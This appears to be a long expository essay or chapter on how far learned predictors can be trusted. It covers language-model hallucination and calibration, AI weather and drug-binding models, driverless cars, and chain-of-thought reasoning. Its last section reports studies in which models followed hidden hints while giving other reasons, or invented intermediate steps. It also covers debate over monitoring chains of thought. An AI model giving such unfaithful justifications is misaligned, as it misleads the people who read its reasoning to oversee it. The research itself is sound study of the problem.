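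Alan Turing found that the proportion of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose the training text gives 100 million birthdays, and 20% of them belong to people whose birthday it mentions only once. Then about 20% of further birthdays would belong to people whose birthdays the text doesn't include. Kalai and colleagues' theorem subtracts allowances for chance and for the number of possible dates, which leaves an error rate of at least 18% if δ is zero. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many others are missing from the training text, and the model may still get those facts right.

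A base model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then it would predict the text badly. Obituary writers know the date of birth and give it, so a model that has learned to imitate obituaries gives one too. Its probabilities may still be sensible even though the sentence it writes is overconfident. If it spreads them evenly over 365 dates, each date gets only about 0.3%, but the sentence states one of them without any sign of doubt.

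The theorem covers arbitrary facts. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such information. They also point out that errors aren't inevitable in every system, since one that used a database and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for anything else, would never invent a birthday.

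### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

Post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model to be helpful and accurate, may not teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" even when p is 1%. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave only partial credit.

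Taking away points for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstaining pay below 75% confidence, L must be 3, since 3/4 is 75%. At 60% confidence, answering then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and at 90% it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

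OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article that accompanied the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column adds the average score with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

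A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Neither model had been warned about a penalty, so they couldn't have adjusted to it. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in each question. They tested four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. So they were overconfident even when they had been told the scoring rule.

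The same study shows how ranking models by accuracy can discourage an improvement. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change.

This makes it plausible that grading sustains guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing grading causes. Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

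### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can also make the probabilities themselves overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions, base models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

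Pretraining favours calibration because it scores predictions by log loss. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss, so training has probably already made such a simple correction. This works only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Much post-training uses a different objective, such as making answers that people prefer more likely, which removes the pressure towards calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, the base version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

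*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training raised expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The post-trained models often gave probabilities of at least 95% to invented answers about obscure subjects. Both models are small, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

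Part of the cause may be the reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a person. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The chat format also seems to contribute. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

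### Can better training remove the overconfidence?

Some of this damage is reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. They used correct examples, some of which asked the model to evaluate its own answers. This lowered its average calibration error to 0.034, compared with 0.135 when they used more reinforcement learning instead. Together with the results for base models, this is good evidence that answering from weights doesn't by itself make a model overconfident.

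But the training data covered the same seven kinds of task as the test. Like any test result, the low calibration error is subject to Hoeffding's condition, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on an eighth kind. The other remedies have similar limits. Training on noise reduced confidence about noise but not about photographs of other objects. An extra class protects only against inputs that are far from the data, and none of these remedies would help with the poisonous lookalike.

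Explicit inference would not automatically help either. The four models that scored below zero in Kalai and colleagues' test were all reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Gaussian process that Johnson and colleagues applied to a buckling problem was also overconfident, although it kept all its cases. Having her notebook would not by itself make the forager any safer in a foreign country, because counting its entries would give her the same 75% as her weights. The notebook would help only if she had recorded where she found each mushroom and thought to check.

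## How do learned predictors perform in settings unlike their training?

Someone deciding whether to trust a learned predictor in a new setting needs to know if the alternatives would do better there. In weather forecasting and drug research, the main alternative is a program that computes answers from physical theory, and researchers can test both on the same new cases. For driverless cars, the natural comparison is with human drivers.

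### Forecasting without the equations

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then advances that estimate in short time steps, using equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. The same equations apply to every storm, including one stronger than any on record.

A learned weather model uses a trained function instead. For FourCastNet, one of the first, the formula is

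x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x(t) describes the atmosphere at time t with 20 variables on a global grid, and θ stands for the network's weights. Its developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They gave the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjusted the weights until its output resembled the state six hours later. To forecast five days ahead, the network takes 20 such steps, using each output as the next input. It doesn't solve any equations of motion or look up similar days in the past.

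Such models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones, and the best are now more accurate on average. They still depend on theory indirectly, because physics-based systems produce their training data and usually the starting state for each forecast.

### Taking away the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which eliminated nearly all storms of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the data. They trained a control version on the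 same amount of data with strong storms included, and two more versions with strong storms removed only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. The test set contained 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The control did about as well as a version trained on all the data, so having less data made little difference. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from these two versions showed pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with pressure staying above 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started forecasts after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, this version predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range covered by the training data.

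The version trained without strong storms forecast an ordinary storm of moderate strength, so nothing in its forecasts looked wrong. Standard scores didn't reveal the problem either, because this version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths.

The model's training data included pressures below 988 hPa, but only in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when moisture condenses. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm, so the examples from outside the tropics didn't help the model predict tropical cyclones.

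Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans did help. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean correctly predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained version on three of the 13 test storms in that region. It did worse on the other ten, perhaps because the western Pacific had supplied about half of all the strong storms.

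FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong cyclones to a new ocean, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Even the fully trained version failed to reproduce the normal balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre, so its good forecasts of intensity don't show that it had learned the underlying physics.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A leading physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

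The learned models could have extrapolated from lighter rain around Dubai. They could also have transferred what they had learned from similar storms that brought at least as much rain elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To test this, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm but left Dubai's records unchanged. The retrained model still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, but it forecast only slightly more than 30 mm of rain.

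This supports translocation, though less clearly than the cyclone experiment does. Besides lacking heavy rain, the altered data included storms that should have produced it but were falsely recorded as producing 30 mm. Any learner trained on such data would learn a false ceiling on rainfall, even one that could otherwise have extrapolated.

### A dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three learned models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month. This gave about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000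 wind records in 2020, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event.

The learned models were usually more accurate than HRES over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too mild for these records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme values in their training data, while physical principles allow HRES to predict more extreme values.

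Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this gap comes from the choice of forecasts to compare. Developers trained GraphCast, one of the three learned models, to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 36°C and a 30% chance of reaching 41°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

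0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 41 = 37.5°C,

which is below the record even though the model may have estimated the chance of a record perfectly. The developers of the other two models used absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median, here an even milder 36°C. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which may or may not include the extreme.

A forecast of the average also looks too mild when it is judged only on days that turned out to be extreme, and the more extreme the day, the larger the apparent error. Errors that grow with the margin by which a record was broken are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on the model's forecasts. Zhang and colleagues knew of this selection problem and also examined events that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast as records. HRES still did better, but there were far fewer of these events.

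Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested a version of that ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its past errors. In the table, a ratio above 1 means records happened more often than the ensemble predicted.

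| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Ratio of observed to predicted records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

Here the method based on explicit theory was overconfident because its forecasts were too cool and too close together, while the learned models were well calibrated even for records. Their advantage was smaller against weather-station readings, where 50–52% of records were higher than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. Wessel and colleagues say that their results, which cover one year and one variable, don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

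A local record may not require extrapolation. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, so a model could forecast it by learning from similar weather elsewhere, as GraphCast seems to have done for the rain in Dubai. This would explain how learned models can do well on record heat even though FourCastNet failed on cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by removing hot days from the training data of WeatherNext 2.

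### Better forecasts from more examples

Newer models still predict the strongest winds poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 predicted the location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the study could score. But it underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. This is probably because ERA5, which supplied most of the training data, understates the winds in cyclones. Further training on more detailed data hadn't removed the bias.

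Google DeepMind addressed this by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the global weather data on which it trained WeatherNext Cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). Five days ahead, the model's average error in a cyclone's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, its average error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a physics-based model that the US government built specifically for hurricanes.

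Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The results show that a learned model can forecast strong storms well when its training includes enough of them, but not how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

The physics-based models also remain useful. For longer forecasts of wind speed, an average of the established models did better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to that average reduced its error by about 6%, partly because the learned model's errors tend to differ from those of the other models.

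### How a drug fits a protein

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. Chemists want to know the drug molecule's pose, its position and orientation in the pocket. Conventional docking programs try many poses and score each with a formula that estimates how well the molecule fits. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, instead learned from experimentally determined structures. It predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's pose together, which researchers call co-folding.

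*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of molecules in a standard benchmark within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the correct pose, and 93.2% when also given the location of the binding pocket. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) found that co-folding systems generally did better than conventional docking but had difficulty with new kinds of pose.

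Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much the systems' performance depends on similarity to their training data. It contains 2,600 structures published after the training data ended, each rated by how closely the molecule and its pose resemble one in that data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports that Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the systems largely memorise poses.

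Newer systems haven't solved the problem. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four systems on 90 molecules from the least familiar part of the benchmark. Each system predicted 25 poses per molecule and gave each a confidence score. If these scores were useful for choosing a pose, the highest-scoring pose should be right much more often than the average one.

| System | Success of the most confident prediction | Average success of all 25 |
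|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

Choosing by confidence gained about three molecules out of 90 for AlphaFold 3, but it was slightly worse than choosing at random for Protenix and OpenDDE. SoupFold, a new method in the same paper, raised OpenDDE's success rate to 24.4%, but no system exceeded 28.9%. The 80.5% on the standard benchmark comes from different molecules, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide to the effect of unfamiliarity.

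*Pyrite* (2026), whose developers have a competing system, similarly reports that confidence ratings from Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 were barely better than chance at ranking different poses of the same molecule. A standard physics-based estimate of binding energy did no better on those poses. Applying explicit theory requires approximations, and even small errors matter because binding depends on small differences between large energies. Both studies tested how well confidence picks the best pose for one molecule. Confidence may still help to separate easy molecules from hard ones.

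In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the building blocks that line a protein's pocket, or parts of the drug molecule, so that the two should no longer fit together. The models sometimes moved the molecule partly out of the way, but they tended to keep the original pose even when atoms would collide or electric charges would repel each other. A program that computed those forces could have used them to reject the pose.

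The altered pocket, like the forager's poisonous lookalike, closely resembles familiar examples but calls for a different answer. These systems' output format may make the problem worse. They always output a pose, much as a classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, so the only ways they can indicate that the molecule might not bind at all are to place it elsewhere or report lower confidence.

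### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

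In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, Fortune) reports that several had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

The safety record and the freeway incidents are compatible, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles contains little information about rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction closure, and that the cars crash 100 times as often there as elsewhere. Their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that do not cause a crash.

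Waymo's system combines trained networks with detailed maps and other engineered software, so its record can't show how safe learned associations alone would be. The news reports also don't establish which part of the system failed at the closure.

### When the pattern breaks

In most of these examples, learned predictors did well when a new case combined familiar parts, such as a strong cyclone in a different ocean, and badly when it went beyond the range of comparable training cases. The failures barely showed in average scores because cases outside that range are rare. Several results don't fit this pattern.

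The systems got the altered proteins wrong even though the proteins were made of familiar parts. Predictors may also get the freeway closure wrong, even though cones, lanes and police cars are all common. A new combination of familiar parts can be unexpectedly hard to predict if one small change reverses the right answer.

Learned models can also fail on rare events within their training range. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a storm turned suddenly. In the study of Dubai's rain, Sun and colleagues also looked at the five heaviest rainstorms of a similar kind in the northern hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included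 such storms with up to 126 mm of rain, yet five days ahead GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30–60 mm.

One cause may be that neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out the small areas where rain is heaviest. A third model, FuXi, smooths its longer forecasts especially strongly. It predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, above the local maximum in its training data. So when a model underestimates an extreme event, the reason isn't always that it can't extrapolate.

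It can also be unclear whether a case is outside the training range. Dubai's rain was far outside the range for Dubai but well within it for the northern hemisphere. Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may represent similar storms in different places in nearly the same way. It would then be interpolating between storms from its training data, even when the forecast looks like extrapolation for that location.

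Whether a case is unlike the training data also depends on which features one compares. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly a drug binds, rather than its pose. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar from training, while the drug's similarity to those in training made no significant difference. A test that sorted cases only by how familiar the drug was would not have shown the effect of protein family. Similarly, someone who checked only air pressure would have thought Hurricane Lee was well within the range of FourCastNet's reduced training data, because that data included storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low.

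## Does explicit reasoning make a prediction more trustworthy?

If the forager still had her notebook, she could argue to her companion that nine of the twelve matching entries were edible and that this mushroom comes from the same kind of place. He could check the count, and if they had just crossed a border, he could object that the place might be different. The fitted weights give the same answer, but they contain no premise he could dispute.

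An argument is easier to correct than a learned association, because the person making it can remove a false case and count again. A general procedure, such as column addition, can also work on inputs unlike any past case.

These advantages depend on the steps being right, and longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. If a conclusion needs ten steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time. Stated steps also help less if they aren't the ones that produced the answer. Language models are useful for studying both problems because the same model can often answer either directly or after writing reasoning text, called a chain of thought.

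### Where written reasoning helps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. This should help most with tasks that take several steps.

Written reasoning can make predictions much more accurate. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested two models on finding the record at a given position in a long text. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 13% to 98% for a Qwen model and from 26% to 78% for a Gemma model. When the task was to count the records in a category, accuracy rose from 32% to 96% for Qwen and from 30% to 62% for Gemma. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested whether models could follow facts that changed over time, and reasoning helped most with questions that linked several scattered facts.

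The benefit also depends on the model. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted astronomical observations into five classes. Reasoning added 7 to 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model. It made no significant difference to a medium-sized Qwen model and made the smallest one much worse. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models read the orientation of symbols on eye charts. With reasoning, Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6%, but its typical response time also rose, from 8 seconds to 85. GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% without extended reasoning to 93.3% with it.

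A model may need written reasoning only while it is learning. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that models' reasoning grew longer early in training and then shorter as they mastered a task. After training, they still performed well when the researchers removed the reasoning text. So explicit inference can turn into a learned association, as it may in people.

### Learning to ask good questions

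Most of these comparisons switch reasoning on or off in a model that is already trained. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model trained to reason before acting with one trained to act directly. Both models played Twenty Questions, in which they tried to identify a hidden target, such as a horse, by asking questions answered yes, no or maybe.

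A good question greatly reduces the player's uncertainty. The expected information gain from a question x is

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | x, y),

where θ is the hidden target, the sum runs over the possible answers y, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose there are 200 equally likely animals and every answer is a clear yes or no. A question that divides them in half gains ln 2, or 0.69 units. "Is it an okapi?" gains only 0.03, because the answer is almost certainly no.

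Calculating a question's expected information gain during a game is slow, so Kriz and colleagues did the calculation during training, as in other forms of amortised inference. They took 1,200 unfinished games about animals and had a small Gemma model propose the next question. GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer would be for each of 200 animals, and the expected information gain calculated from these estimates became the model's reward. One version wrote out its reasoning before the question, and training adjusted both the reasoning and the question. The direct version learned to produce the question alone. Both versions then played games about animals that had not been targets in training, and about plants, celebrities and countries. Each set of 50 games ran three times.

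The direct version did better than the untrained model on animals, celebrities and countries but worse on plants. The reasoning version solved the most games in all four categories, with 43.3% on animals and 40.7% on plants but only 17.3% on celebrities. Its questions also yielded the most information in every category except celebrities.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain this success. When Kriz and colleagues switched on reasoning in the untrained model, it solved fewer games in every category. They also tested a method that explicitly calculates information gain during the game, using the model's guesses about the possible targets and answers. It took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for the trained reasoning model, and did only modestly better than the untrained model with reasoning. The accuracy of an explicit calculation is limited by its premises, which here were the model's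 unreliable guesses.

Training can also rest on bad premises. When Kriz and colleagues trained the reasoning model on a list of 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, its success rate on animals fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. Asking "Is it a mammal?" had not helped it in training, because every animal on the list was a mammal.

A harder test of transfer used a separate reasoning model trained on disease-guessing games. The model questioned simulated patients, and GPT-5 made a diagnosis from their answers. When the trained model asked the questions instead of the untrained one, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases whose diagnoses had not been on the training list (about four more correct diagnoses), and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties (about five more). The test did not include a version without explicit reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning made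 the skill transfer.

The Twenty Questions results favour reasoning, but with some uncertainty. The repeated games tested the same trained models, so retraining might change their ranking, at least where the differences are small. The reasoning version also did more computation before each question, which might be why it transferred better, whether or not its written steps made sense to a reader.

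### Where written reasoning does harm

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they think in words. People who describe a face can become worse at recognising it, and in some versions of Reber's grammar task, people told to look for rules do worse than those who just study the strings. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave six tasks of this kind to language models. They expected reasoning to hurt performance only where the models shared the human limitation, such as the difficulty of putting a face into words.

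In the grammar task, each prompt contained 15 legal strings and a new one to classify. Half of the new strings were legal, and the rest had one wrong letter. In the face task, the model had to find the same person among five pictures. In the third task, it had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly with feedback.

| Task | Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
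|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, accuracy | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Grammar, accuracy | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Grammar, accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Faces, accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles, passes needed | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Vehicles, passes needed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |

On Liu and colleagues' grammar task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23.1 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. This is better evidence of the effect of reasoning than the larger drop they report, 36.3 points, which compares two different models on a subset of the problems, GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview reasoning (57.7%).

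The vehicle task suggests how the harm arises. One feature predicted a vehicle's label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour. The prompt contained all the earlier vehicles with their correct labels, so a model could find the right label by matching the colour. Answering directly, GPT-4o got every label right by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it plateaued at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule. It seems to have relied on a plausible generalisation instead of a reliable lookup. The earlier cases were in the prompt either way, so having the evidence available doesn't ensure that explicit reasoning will use it well.

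*The Curse of CoT* (2025) gives a similar explanation for other tasks in which models learn a pattern from examples. The rules models write down are often wrong, and following them introduces errors. Models still answer some questions correctly after writing down a wrong rule, apparently because they also recognise the pattern without stating it.

On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues didn't expect models to share the human weakness. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting some logical contradictions from 53% to 94%. It also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, where people may struggle to keep all the details in mind. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. Because Liu and colleagues picked tasks already known to cause people trouble, their results can't show how often reasoning does harm in ordinary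 use.

Reasoning still lowers accuracy on some tasks in newer models. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it when the prompt included four examples. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer had been right. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking makes most of the models tested read "some" or "or" more literally, so they take "some students passed" to be true even if all of them did. That reading is correct in a logic exercise but can miss what a speaker meant. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. These results don't show how the leading models of late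 2026 would do on Liu and colleagues' grammar task, but they make it unlikely that the problem was limited to the models of 2024.

Departing from a learned association can also improve a prediction. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of implicit bias may draw on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammar tasks. If so, reasoning that weakens the effect of this learning would reduce bias but also lower accuracy on the grammar tasks. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on whether the association was reliable.

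Reasoning can also leave a bad association in place. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that, when judging sources, four models treated those with specious numbers much like those with plausible methods, whether or not the models reasoned first.

### Does the text show what produced the answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 described a method it had not used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such mismatches are systematic. They set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The chain of thought doesn't have to describe every internal computation.

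Researchers can test these conditions by putting a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which models often switched to the suggested answer and then gave other reasons for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

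Barez and colleagues consider some failures of explicit reasoning worse than others. A justification built around a hidden hint is actively misleading. It is less serious when a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the correction. The model's answer is right, but a reader who followed the text would get a wrong one. When a model takes a shortcut that it doesn't mention, its reasoning is incomplete but can still be useful if someone validates it.

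Looking inside a model can show more directly whether the answer depends on the text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching, the method that revealed look-ahead in Leela. They replaced the model's internal values at the positions of the reasoning text with values from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely the reference answer became. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of other positions. Apart from adjustments for very small effects, their score is

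(R − C) / (R + C),

where R is the drop from replacing the reasoning and C is the drop in the control, with negative scores set to zero. If R is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the score is 0.5.

Averaged over layers, the score was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model trained specifically to reason, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. So models vary greatly in how much they depend on their written reasoning, and larger models don't always depend on it more. A model with a low score may still have used the text, because it may already have copied the relevant information to other positions. The experiments also used small models, and the comparison between the two Phi models used 20 questions.

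Readers can also misjudge which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to end with the right answer. This probability was high from the first step to the last in 61% of responses with thinking on and 24% with it off. When the probability was high throughout, the problem was effectively solved before the response began, so even a step that looks decisive may have changed very little.

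Researchers disagree about how much unfaithful reasoning matters. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and estimate that about 22% relied on them as an account of how a model reached its answers. They want researchers to test for faithfulness first, but still recommend reading chains of thought to monitor models. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, because an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but may still be accurate in other respects. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* is more optimistic, arguing that a model is easier to oversee when it can't easily control its written reasoning.

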